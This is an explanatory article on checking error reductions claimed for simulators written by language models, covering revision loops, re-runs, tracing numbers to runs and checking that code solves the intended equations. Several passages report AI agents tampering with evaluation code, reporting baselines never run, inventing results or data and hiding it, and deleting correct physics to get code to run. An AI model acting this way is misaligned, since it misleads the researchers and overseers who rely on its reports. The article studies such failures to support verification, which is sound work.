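# Checking Error Reductions Claimed for Simulation Code Written by Language Models

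## How language models write simulators and what an error reduction claims

A simulator is a program that computes how a system's state changes over time, given a starting state, inputs and parameters. Engineers use simulators to test a power grid before they build it, and health authorities use them to compare an early lockdown with a late one. People used to write these programs by hand, but since about 2024 researchers have also used large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code) to write them. In many current systems, the language model revises its program several times, each time after receiving a report of how far the program's output is from reference data. Papers often report the result as a single percentage, the amount by which the revisions reduced the error.

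A language model can also act as the simulator and predict the next state in its output. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the case where the model only writes the code that runs the simulation. Code has the advantage that other people can read it, re-run it and check it for mistakes.

### Structure, parameters and trajectories

Take a cup of coffee on a kitchen table. Its state is a single number, the temperature T. Newton's law of cooling makes the coffee lose heat in proportion to the gap between its own temperature and that of the room, R, so a program can step forward in time with one line:

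new T = T − k × Δt × (T − R)

With coffee at 90 °C, a room at 20 °C, k = 0.05 per minute and a time step Δt of one minute, the program gives 86.5 °C after one minute and 83.2 °C after two. The resulting list of temperatures is a trajectory, the sequence of states from one run or one recorded experiment. Someone who puts a thermometer in a real cup and notes the reading every minute gets a reference trajectory, against which to compare the program's output. (A trusted simulator can supply one too.)

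The simulator's structure is the set of equations and rules it encodes, which here is the cooling rule. The numbers in the structure are its parameters. Some are physical, like k and R, and some are numerical, like Δt. Calibration means adjusting parameters until the simulated trajectory matches the reference. Changing k from 0.05 to 0.04 changes only a parameter, whereas adding a term for heat lost to evaporation changes the structure and usually adds a parameter.

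The program can go wrong in two ways. First, it can solve its equations badly. With a time step of ten minutes, it gives 55 °C after ten minutes, although the exact solution of the same cooling law is 62.5 °C. Code verification checks whether a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Second, the equations and parameters may not describe the real system well enough for a stated use, which is what model validation checks. Even an exact solution of Newton's law may fail validation, because real coffee also loses heat by evaporation.

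Calibration can hide the first fault. Suppose the real cup followed Newton's law with k = 0.05. Fitting k with the ten-minute step would return about 0.039, and the simulated temperature would match the thermometer at every ten-minute reading because the error in k would cancel the error from the time step. No error message would appear. A run that finishes normally but gives wrong results is called a silent failure. *MarkovSim* (2026), on an agent that builds engineering simulations one step at a time, adds checks on the model to the usual run-time checks because successful execution does not guarantee a physically sound model.

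### The revision loop in G-Sim

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), Dainese, Merler and colleagues had a language model write Python versions of 18 control and physics environments. They scored each program by the fraction of recorded transitions it reproduced. They also showed the language model the program's wrong predictions on the same recordings, so the score measured how well the program fitted those recordings. WorldCoder, also from 2024, took a similar approach in small grid worlds.

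*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) instead has the language model write the simulator's structure and a conventional search fit the numbers. *SOCIA-EVO* (Hua, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2026) also separates these tasks. Holt and colleagues tried G-Sim on an epidemic, a retailer's supply chain and a hospital with limited beds. All the reference trajectories came from simulators that they had written by hand, so a low error means agreement with another program and doesn't show whether the simulator would match a real epidemic. For the epidemic, they describe 100 training, 100 validation and 100 test trajectories, each 60 days long.

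Each round begins with a prompt that gives the language model, OpenAI's o1, a written description of the system, a skeleton of functions to fill in, and an instruction to reach the lowest possible validation error. In the first round, the prompt includes no trajectories. The model returns a complete program, including a permitted range for every parameter.

Calibration comes next and does not involve the language model. An evolutionary search runs for ten generations with 200 sets of parameter values in each, favouring the sets with the lowest mean squared error against the training trajectories. Holt and colleagues offer an alternative, simulation-based inference, which runs the simulator 1,000 times to estimate a probability distribution over the parameters and then takes its mean.

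The next step compares the calibrated program's output with the validation trajectories. Because an epidemic involves chance, two equally correct simulators will give different case numbers for the same day. The main score, the Wasserstein distance, therefore compares distributions of outcomes. It measures roughly how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The evaluation also includes a mean squared error for each state variable (susceptible, infected, recovered).

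The language model next receives the earlier programs, their fitted parameter values and their validation errors, and writes suggestions for a new program. It receives these suggestions again when it writes that program. Holt and colleagues typically allow five rounds, and stop sooner if three in a row bring no improvement. The loop returns the program with the lowest validation Wasserstein distance. The test trajectories are used only after this program has been selected.

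One logged revision from the epidemic task shows how little a round can achieve. The first program was a textbook model with an infection rate and a recovery rate, and its infection rule already had the same form as the one in the reference simulator. Its validation distance was 0.414. One suggestion was to let recovered people fall ill again, and the second program added a third parameter for reinfection. The distance rose to 0.474. Calibration had set the new parameter to −0.010, outside the range of 0 to 0.2 in the program's own code, and a safeguard turned the resulting negative probability into zero, so nobody in the revised simulation was ever reinfected. The only other changes were a slightly altered infection formula and new values for the two original rates.

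The reference data in such a loop need names that say what influence they had:

- The **feedback set** consists of the reference trajectories whose errors the language model receives, directly or as scores, while it revises the code.
- The **selection set** consists of the trajectories used to choose among finished candidates. Machine learning usually calls this the validation set.
- The **held-out set** consists of trajectories that influenced neither the revision nor the choice of the code, and that serve only for the final measurement.

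G-Sim uses its validation trajectories for both feedback and selection. Holt and colleagues call them held-out, but only the test trajectories are. Giving the language model scores instead of the validation data themselves does not make those data held-out, since a score can carry a good deal of information. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a language model changes only parameters and cannot run the simulator, yet it receives the signed errors for each age group and uses them to find the groups that the simulation gets wrong.

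### Taking apart "the revision cut error by 40%"

An error reduction is the fall in a stated error measure from a baseline, the simulator version that serves as the point of comparison, to the revised simulator on a stated set of trajectories:

error reduction = (baseline error − revised error) / baseline error

If the coffee simulator's average error falls from 2 °C to 1.2 °C, the reduction is 40%. A fall from 20 °C to 12 °C is also a 40% reduction, but a simulator with an average error of 12 °C is still useless for deciding when to drink the coffee. A paper should therefore always report both errors along with the percentage.

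In G-Sim's supply-chain task, the average test error was 2.63 for the language model's first program and 1.55 for the full loop with evolutionary search, a reduction of 41%. A reader needs six facts to interpret that figure.

| Fact | In G-Sim's supply-chain result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The first program, before any calibration |
| Error measure | Wasserstein distance between simulated next states |
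| Trajectories | Test trajectories from a hand-written simulator |
| Code version | The program that the loop returned in each trial |
| Number of runs | Five trials; 95% intervals of ±2.79 for the baseline and ±1.39 for the full loop |
| Choice of the final candidate | Lowest Wasserstein distance on the validation trajectories |

The percentage reduction depends heavily on the baseline. Holt and colleagues also tested the first program with calibration but no structural changes. In the supply chain, this version did badly, with an average error of 9.89, which raises the full loop's reduction to 84%. In the epidemic, using the calibrated baseline lowers the reduction. The full loop's error of 0.405 is 65% below the uncalibrated program's 1.17 but only 14% below the 0.469 that calibration achieved by itself, and the intervals around 0.405 and 0.469 overlap. Calibration therefore accounts for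 most of the 65%. Measuring what the structural revisions contributed requires comparing the full loop with the calibrated baseline.

The logged epidemic revision made the Wasserstein distance 14% worse but reduced the mean squared error for all three state variables, by about 5% in total. An author who reported only the squared error could truthfully call the revision an improvement. The size of a difference also depends on the measure. When Holt and colleagues calibrated the same epidemic structure by their two routes, the Wasserstein distances differed by a factor of 1.6 and the mean squared errors by a factor of more than 350. The test measure in G-Sim is also computed only one step ahead, so it does not directly capture errors that build up over 60 days.

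If a claim doesn't say which trajectories the error was measured on, the reduction may reflect only memorization. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested a program that looked up the most similar of 10,000 stored transitions. It reproduced eight out of eight familiar runs exactly but scored 30% on a test suite that covered every branch of the rules. Those worlds were rule-based, not physical, but the coffee simulator has the same weakness. Recordings that all start at 50 °C contain almost no information about the effect of evaporation at 90 °C. The simulator's intended use also matters. For board games, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that accuracy on random trajectories does not guarantee that a simulator is adequate for actual play.

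A reported error has to be matched to the version of the code that produced it. In the epidemic log, the newest program was not the best one after the second round. Someone who saved the newest program but reported the best score would publish 0.414 and get 0.474 on re-running the code. Averages are harder to match to code. The five trials of G-Sim presumably end in five different programs, so the 1.55 in the supply chain would be an average across them, not the error of any one program.

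The number of runs also matters because chance enters twice, once when the language model generates code and again when a random simulator runs. The supply-chain results, 2.63 ± 2.79 and 1.55 ± 1.39, are compatible with a large improvement or none, so the 41% reduction is almost uninformative. A single trial would have produced an equally precise-looking percentage without showing the spread. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) therefore asks for repeated runs and error bars in evaluations of such agents.

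A held-out set stays held out only if it isn't used to choose the final candidate. *LLM-ACES* (2026), on a system that searches for differential equations, uses validation data to select the best-scoring equation for each state variable separately, which leaves other data free for the final test. According to Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, most earlier systems select candidates using general-purpose measures such as mean squared error or Wasserstein distance, while their own method weights each candidate by the estimated probability of the observed data under it. Either rule can be sound, but if researchers compare twenty candidates on the test trajectories and report the winner, they have used the test set for selection, and part of the error reduction may be luck.

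*DynaSeek* (Zhen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of these facts for its claim. It uses a language model to propose equations for an inverter, the device that feeds power from solar panels or batteries into the grid. It used 14 recorded disturbances for calibration, 7 for scoring candidates and 12 for the final test. The test disturbances had depths and durations of voltage drop that the search had not included. The paper names four competing methods as baselines and chooses candidates by a validation score with a small penalty for complexity. Over six random seeds, the average normalised error was 0.0011 for small disturbances and 0.029 for large ones, roughly a hundredth and a tenth of the best competitor's. Because the baselines are other methods rather than an earlier version of the same simulator, these ratios do not measure how much any one revision reduced the error.

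The search history in DynaSeek also shows that a low error alone doesn't establish that a simulator is correct. In round 41, the best candidate reached its target score while still lacking part of the controller's internal memory. Zhen and colleagues explain that a model with such a gap can still fit the recorded events if its other terms are tuned to compensate, but can then drift under new disturbances. A separate diagnostic revealed the missing memory, and the search added it over the next few rounds.

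*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* describes it as an open question whether building and running the program will catch the kinds of mistakes that agents make in simulation models. The six facts therefore need their own checks. Re-running the code and tracing each number to a run establishes the code version and the number of runs. Code verification establishes which equations the program actually solves. Recomputing the errors of both versions tests the baseline and the measure. Fresh trajectories, used in neither the revision nor the selection, show whether the reduction holds outside the data that produced it. A parameter audit compares every parameter before and after the revision with the changes the authors report. In the epidemic log, this audit would have found the reinfection rate of −0.010.

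## Re-running the simulator and tracing each reported number to a run

Suppose a report says that a language model's revision cut the coffee simulator's average error from 2.0 °C to 1.2 °C, a reduction of 40%. Anyone who has both programs and the thermometer readings can try to get the same two numbers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Recover the exact baseline and the exact revised code, together with the parameter values that each version used.
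2. Build a clean environment, meaning a computer or software container that holds only what the authors list.
3. Take an evaluation script that the language model could not edit.
4. Run both versions on the same trajectories, with the same starting states and inputs.
5. Compare both errors and the percentage with the report, using a tolerance chosen in advance.

None of this requires running the language model again, because the 40% is a claim about two particular programs. The model would probably write a different program on a second attempt, so repeating the whole revision loop tests whether the method tends to produce improvements.

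### Recovering the code and its environment

A revision loop creates many similar programs, and the newest is not always the one that produced the reported error, as in G-Sim's epidemic log. Version-control tools such as Git give every saved state of the code an identifier calculated from its contents, so changing a single character changes the identifier. A report should give this identifier for both versions it compares. The code alone may not be enough to reproduce an error. For a G-Sim program, for example, a reviewer also needs the calibrated parameter values.

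The environment has to be clean because the authors' computer may contain unlisted software that the program needs. The available figures come from general software, not simulators. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave 50 programming tasks in four languages to three coding agents, which are language models that write files and run commands. They told each agent to list every software package its program needed, with exact versions, and then tried the program in a fresh container. Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded at the first attempt in 86% of the Python tasks, but in only 36% of the C++ tasks and 18% of the Java tasks. Google's Gemini Code Assist did worst in Python (32%) and much better in C++ (80%). An earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), found that 68.3% of 300 agent-written projects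 ran without changes.

In the 2026 study, nearly all the failed programs ran after the agents saw the error messages and made repairs, usually within three rounds. But a reviewer who installs whatever makes the program run may end up with different package versions from the authors, and the difference may not cause an error message. Al Jannat, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSim*, ran 96 simulations of graphics processors and then swapped one package for a copy that differed in a single line. Eight simulations crashed, and 66 of the other 88 gave different results without warning, with an average shift of 1.08% and a maximum of 14.66%. Some of the smaller shifts may be ordinary variation, because repeated runs with unchanged packages had a typical spread of 1.31% when the simulated processor had 16 compute units.

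To prevent such shifts, Al Jannat and colleagues record the package versions from the first successful run and reuse them in every later one. *Variability in Cosmological Hydrodynamical Simulations* (2026) also holds constant the compiler and its settings, the software that passes messages between processors, the processor model and the number of cores.

### Why the baseline needs a re-run too

A 1% shift in a simulator's output can change its error by far more than 1%, because the error is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the baseline predicts 82 °C when the thermometer reads 80 °C, an error of 2 °C. If a package update lowers the prediction by 1%, to 81.2 °C, the error falls to 1.2 °C, a 40% reduction with no revision to the code. Researchers who measured the baseline before the update and the revised version after it would credit the language model with the whole improvement.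 Re-running only the revised version would return 1.2 °C and seem to confirm the report. To find the mistake, a checker has to run both versions in the same environment.

The reported baseline may also never have been run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 117 papers written by AI agents and found cases where the agent reported results for baselines it had never run.

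The evaluation script needs protection because anyone who can edit it can change both errors. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents tampered with evaluation code when they had the chance. A reviewer can keep the script outside the folder where the model works. Testing the script on an invented trajectory that is exactly 2 °C too warm throughout also helps, since it should return an error of 2 °C. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewing agents read-only access so that the agents could not alter the evidence.

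### When the same code gives different numbers

Unlike the coffee simulator, the epidemic simulators use random numbers. A generator produces these from a starting number called the seed, and the same program with the same seed normally produces the same epidemic. A reviewer can use the authors' seeds to repeat the original runs, and new seeds to test whether the improvement was luck.

A fair comparison of the baseline and the revised version uses averages over many seeds, because running both with the same seed does not give them the same chance events. If the revision adds one random draw per day, for instance to decide who falls ill again, every later random number is used for a different event. Calibration by random search also depends on a seed, so a reviewer should start from the saved parameter values and treat repeating the calibration as a separate test.

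Even without random numbers, two runs can differ because computers round after each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds numbers one after another always gets the same result. On a graphics processor, thousands of threads may contribute to one sum in an unpredictable order. For this reason, *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025) describes bit-for-bit repeatability as very hard to guarantee on these processors. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that these differences accumulate in iterative algorithms. A simulator is iterative because each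 step starts from the rounded result of the last. In a chaotic system such as the ocean, two runs that initially differ only in the last digit eventually diverge.

Programmers can remove some of this variation. In a program that simulates fluids as particles, *HTMPC* (2024) switches the sums to fixed-point arithmetic, which reserves a set number of digits for the whole part of each number and gives the same total whatever order the numbers are added in. The particle trajectories are then identical on any number of processors, as long as the processor architecture, compiler and compiler settings stay the same.

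How much a change of hardware affects the output depends on the program. For *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a co-author repeated 1,280 simulations of human physiology on a second computer, with an AMD processor and Linux instead of an Intel processor and Windows. Every continuous steady-state value was identical to the last bit, and only three derived statistics differed, by about 10⁻¹⁴. But *Towards FAIR Astrophysical Simulations* (2026) calls identical output practically infeasible on the supercomputers that astrophysicists use, partly because system upgrades can change the order of operations. Repeatability can also vary for a single program. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), which describes a version of the ocean model FESOM2, reports exact repeats on one device but only approximate ones on several graphics processors. A coffee or epidemic simulator that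 runs on one processor core should behave like the physiology program, so any mismatch there needs an explanation.

### Choosing a tolerance

A reviewer has to decide what counts as "the same number" before seeing the result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which is about running language models, distinguishes three standards that also suit simulators: outputs that match exactly, a score that stays within a stated tolerance, or averages over repeated runs that fall within a stated interval.

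In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code translate about 74,000 lines of FESOM2 from Fortran into C, and then into a version that also runs on graphics processors. They used several standards for how closely two versions had to agree, depending on what had changed between them.

| Change between the two runs | Required agreement |
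|---|---|
| New programming framework, with the same compiler, no threads and a fixed number of processes | Identical output over a simulated year |
| Sums split across processor threads | Differences of at most about 10⁻¹² per step |
| Graphics processor | Differences below a set ceiling for each variable over 20 steps |
| New programming language | Close agreement in statistics over five simulated years |

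The ceilings for the graphics processor worked well because a real bug exceeded the normal rounding differences about a thousandfold. A reviewer can set a similar ceiling for another simulator by running the unchanged program several times and measuring the spread. However, short runs can miss errors. One translation error changed a stabilising constant from 0.1 to 10⁻⁹, and the simulated Arctic became unstable only after about 110 days, and only at the longer time step used in production. A re-run should therefore cover the full duration in the report, at the same time step.

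*An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) sets the tolerance to zero for chemistry code that agents convert to a new form. A reviewer can then decide mechanically whether the code passes, which helps when they cannot read it. Zero tolerance makes sense there because the conversion is not meant to change the results. A revision that reduces error has to change the output, so a reviewer can require exact agreement between two runs of the same version, but not between the baseline and the revised version.

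*Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) describes ensemble consistency testing, which can be used when exact agreement isn't possible. Researchers make a set of control runs and test whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from them.

When a re-run is used to check an error reduction, the tolerance must be small compared with the difference between the two reported errors. If the reported errors are 2.0 °C for the baseline coffee simulator and 1.2 °C for the revised one, a tolerance of 0.5 °C would accept a re-run that gave 1.5 °C for the baseline and 1.7 °C for the revised simulator, even though the revision increased the error in that re-run. Rounding sets a lower limit on the tolerance. Because the reported errors are rounded to the nearest 0.1 °C, they are compatible with any reduction from 36% to 44%, so a re-run that gives 38% does not contradict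 the report.

Results from a random simulator can vary so much between runs that agreement between a re-run and the reported number means little. In G-Sim's supply chain, for example, the interval around the full loop's error includes the baseline's error.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A re-run may show that the revised coffee simulator has an error of 1.2 °C on the training trajectories, while the report gives 1.2 °C as the error on the test trajectories. A run did produce this number, but the report misstates its provenance, which is the record of the run, code version and data used to produce it.

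Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happens in AI-written research papers, though not specifically in simulator revisions. They used a public benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of fifteen recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. A language model had judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and 450 of the 540 judgments were integrity failures. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check when each submission's four judgments were combined.

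Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments, criterion by criterion. The most common failures were mismatches between the paper's description and its code (52% of the criteria of this kind) and numbers that the judge could not trace (38%). One paper claimed 400 training rounds, but the logs recorded 320. Another claimed ten seeds, but the agent had run nine. Hard-coded results, a more blatant form of cheating, caused failures in only 1% of the relevant criteria.

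They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, comparing each with the agent's result files.

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value belongs to another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting, or a mistake in extracting the number | 45 |

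Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but came from the wrong source. The sample contained extra numbers that an automatic checker could confirm, and correcting for this put that share at 81%. The six numbers missing from the files may not have been invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

Several of the mix-ups would directly distort an error reduction. Agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, the baseline's result as the new method's, and a single seed's result as an average over three. In one paper, the only match for a reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

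The obvious automatic test is to search the result files for the reported number. This cannot catch a misattributed number, which is in the files by definition. It also passes many wrong numbers by coincidence, since the files can contain thousands of values. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported numbers, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files. In their two samples of hand-labelled claims, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

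Their own checker also compares the words around each number. It collects the words near the number in the paper (C) and the words that label a matching value in the result files (E). File labels count, but the agent's prose and code do not. The checker then calculates

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets and |C ∪ E| the number in either. Suppose a paper gives the coffee result as "revised simulator, mean test error 1.20", which has five words. A file entry labelled "revised, mean, test, error" shares four of them, and the score is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. An entry labelled "baseline, run, time" that also happens to be 1.20 scores zero.

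Next, the checker repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one, from 1.10 to 1.30 in this example. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every false value. In one of the real papers, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and passed with a score of 0.38. A result of 0.1000 in another passage matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting, at 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

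The checker certified 85 numbers, and human labelers judged 78 of them (92%) traceable. In the submissions set aside for the final test, they judged 27 of 29 certified numbers traceable. The comparison of words accounted for most of the rejections of misattributed numbers. Using the false values cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The method can still match a claim to a closely related but wrong result. If the coffee files contained only an entry labelled "revised, mean, training, error", that entry would share three words with the claim about the test error and score 0.55, far above the threshold. Reviewers checking an error reduction should therefore read the matching entry, even when the number is certified.

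A number that the checker does not certify may still be traceable to a run. On the final test submissions, the checker found only about a third of the traceable numbers, and 19 of the 31 numbers it left uncertified were traceable. It often missed them because a sentence reported several results at once. A language model given the same evidence found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest certifying what the checker can confirm and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

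They also ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from the two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. These rates come from a single benchmark, and members of the research team did the hand labelling, though two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

Having a program copy the results into the report directly from labelled files can prevent most misattribution. Each of the two errors behind an error reduction should have an entry that names the code version, parameter file, package versions, trajectories, seed and evaluation script. Al Jannat and colleagues' platform stores much of this automatically. It saves a fixed copy of each simulation's settings at launch, so later edits cannot change the record.

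### Mismatched papers, invented data and missing records

Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI-written papers disagree with their own code and logs. They had three agents write 39 computer science papers each and checked every paper. They found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They call these papers fabricated, but the counts include papers whose only fault was reporting a setting that differed from the code. Some agents did invent results, and Claude Code occasionally did so after an experiment had failed. Because the rates vary so widely, one agent's rate is a poor guide to another's.

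*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what models do when data are missing. Seven models were each given three tasks whose data files were empty or badly incomplete, and each model attempted each task three times. The instructions forbade the models to stop or report failure. In 36 of the 63 runs, the model completed the task with synthetic data, and in 13 of the 63 it did not disclose this. One file contained column headings but no rows, yet Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows and wrote a maintenance schedule based on them. Without the instruction to keep going, models still used synthetic data in 35 runs but hid it in only 2. The paper says that every model invented data in all three tasks, but its counts do not support this.

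A re-run won't reveal invented reference trajectories, because the simulator will match them just as well the second time. To detect them, the reviewer has to compare the data files with their original source, such as a thermometer's log.

Tracing a number also requires records that many developers do not publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released code for 20 of them, but seeds or execution traces (logs of what the system did) for only 9. The paper did not test whether the released code runs. With code alone, a reviewer may be able to produce new results but cannot establish which run produced a published number.

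### What a successful re-run leaves open

A re-run may fail because of a missing package or an unlisted seed, so a failure does not prove that a claimed reduction is false. A re-run can also succeed when the simulator is flawed. If the coffee simulator still has the ten-minute time step and the value of k that compensates for it, every re-run will return the same small error.

Re-running the same trajectories also repeats any flaw in how they were selected. The re-run will give exactly the same 1.2 °C error even if the language model received those thermometer readings during the revision, or if the authors reported only the best of many runs without saying so.

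## Checking that the code solves the intended equations

A coffee simulator can match a thermometer while using the wrong law of cooling. Suppose a language model wrote a program in which the coffee loses 3.1 °C every minute, whatever the temperature of the room:

new T = T − 3.1 × Δt

For the first five minutes, this program stays within half a degree of Newton's law with k = 0.05, so a reviewer whose readings stop there would see only a small error. After an hour, it predicts −96 °C, while Newton's law gives 23.5 °C. The program runs without errors, and a smaller time step doesn't change its output because it already solves the equation in its code exactly. To find the fault, the reviewer has to compare that equation with the intended one or run the program on a problem with a known answer.

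### Two simulations that ran with the wrong physics

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) describes several such faults in input files for MOOSE, an open-source program that simulates heat flow, deformation and other physical processes. An input file lists the terms of the equations that MOOSE solves. In these examples a language model wrote the file, and every simulation converged, meaning that the solver settled on an answer to the equations in the file.

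One prompt asked for transient heat conduction in a steel rod, in other words how the rod's temperature changes over time. Along the length of the rod, the equation is

ρc ∂T/∂t = λ ∂²T/∂x²

The left side is the heat each piece of the rod stores as it warms (ρ is density and c is heat capacity). The right side is the heat flowing in from the neighbouring pieces (λ is conductivity). The language model included the conduction term but left out the time derivative, so MOOSE solved λ ∂²T/∂x² = 0 and reached the final temperatures in a single time step. If one end of the rod stays at 100 °C and the other at 0 °C, the final temperatures fall in a straight line along the rod. A real steel rod one metre long takes hours to reach these temperatures, but readings taken the next day would match the faulty simulation.

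Another prompt specified convective cooling on one side of an object. The surface should have lost 2 watts per square metre for every degree it was warmer than its surroundings, which were at 20 K. The model instead fixed the surface itself at 20 K, which caused an error of about 80 K near that side. Under very strong cooling, such as in fast-flowing water, a surface does stay close to the temperature of its surroundings, so measurements from such an experiment would not expose the mistake.

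### Reconstructing the equations from the input file

Each term in a MOOSE equation comes from a block in the input file called a kernel, so a program can work backwards from the file to the equation. The reconstruction by Song and colleagues does the following:

1. It looks up each kernel in a table, which gives the variable, the type of term (such as diffusion or a heat source) and the coefficient.
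2. It records the boundary conditions, the starting values and the material properties.
3. It records whether the file asks for a steady solution or one that changes over time.
4. It lists any kernel that is missing from the table and leaves it out of the comparison.

For the steel rod, the reconstructed equation would have a conduction term and no time derivative. The table covers 762 of the 766 terms in the study's reference files. The reconstruction doesn't use a language model, so the same file always gives the same equation. Different kernels for the same term count as equal, and variable names don't matter.

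The Intent Fidelity Score (IFS) then compares this equation with a reference. Every item in the reference becomes a checkpoint j with a weight wⱼ, and failⱼ is 1 if the file gets that item wrong and 0 otherwise:

IFS = 1 − (Σ wⱼ × failⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ)

Song and colleagues chose weights for different errors by expert judgement. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2, a wrong value in an otherwise correct term 1, and a missing source term 0.7.

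As a simplified example, suppose the rod has five checkpoints, with weights in parentheses: the time derivative (4), conduction (3), two boundary conditions (2 each) and the starting temperature (2). Leaving out the time derivative gives a score of 1 − 4/13 = 0.69. Using the wrong type of boundary condition at one end gives 1 − 2/13 = 0.846, just under the study's threshold of 0.85. In a larger model with a total weight of 23, the same mistake gives 0.91 and the file passes. A reviewer should therefore read the list of failed checkpoints even when the score is high.

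### Results on MooseBench

Song and colleagues tested language models on MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation tasks in seven areas of physics, including heat conduction, elasticity and flow through porous rock. Each task has a description in ordinary technical language and an expert-written input file, which supplies the reference equation. When writing a file in one attempt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.74 on average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.60. The most common problem was in the boundary conditions, where 56% to 66% of the files had at least one mismatch.

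The main experiment compared two kinds of feedback. In execution-only repair, the model received MOOSE's error messages. In the other condition, it first wrote the equations it inferred from the prompt, then received a list of differences between those and the equations in its file. A fixed program filled in missing technical details in both conditions.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
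|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

After execution-only repair, 39–40% of all 220 cases ran but fell below the threshold. This was about half of the cases that ran. A file counted as having run if it started solving before its first error or produced no error within two seconds, so some of these simulations may never have finished.

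Error messages can also lead a model to remove correct physics. One elasticity file referred to a material property that it had not defined. A model asked to fix any problems deleted the terms for mechanical stress, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In a separate test, DeepSeek, told to prioritize getting the code to run, replaced a two-dimensional simulation of a steel part absorbing carbon with a one-dimensional heat problem that contained no carbon.

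Feedback about equations helped, but 28–31% of the cases still ran with a low score. One reason may be that the feedback compares the file with the model's own interpretation of the prompt, so a misreading affects both. Checker errors can also lower scores. One file scored 0.80 partly because the checker read a diffusivity as text instead of a number.

### What the score cannot see

MOOSE divides an object into a mesh of cells. The score doesn't measure whether the cells are small enough, whether the solver converged, how large the numerical error is, or whether the intended equations describe the real system.

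The check also misses many coefficients, because MOOSE files often define them separately from the terms that use them. In one example, the prompt gave a thermal conductivity of 3 and the model wrote 0.3, so heat spread ten times too slowly in a simulation that looked plausible. Of the 766 imperfect first-attempt files that Song and colleagues examined, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials. Those files scored 0.94 on average.

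Feedback about equations may make the coefficients worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received this feedback without the software that filled in details, the part of its score for terms rose from 0.75 to 0.91, but the part for coefficients fell from 0.74 to 0.49. Song and colleagues therefore added a Material Consistency Score, the share of reference coefficients and material properties that the file reproduces. Of the 176 files they could compare this way, 32 had a high fidelity score but a low material score.

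The reconstruction also requires code in which the terms are named. Song and colleagues got it to work in small trials with four other simulation languages, but an ordinary Python program like those in G-Sim has no table of kernels to consult. For such a program, a reviewer can use older tests based only on what the program computes.

### Manufactured solutions

In the method of manufactured solutions, the reviewer chooses the answer first and then builds a problem that has this answer. For the coffee, take the intended equation with an extra source of heat, S(t):

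dT/dt = −0.05 × (T − 20) + S(t)

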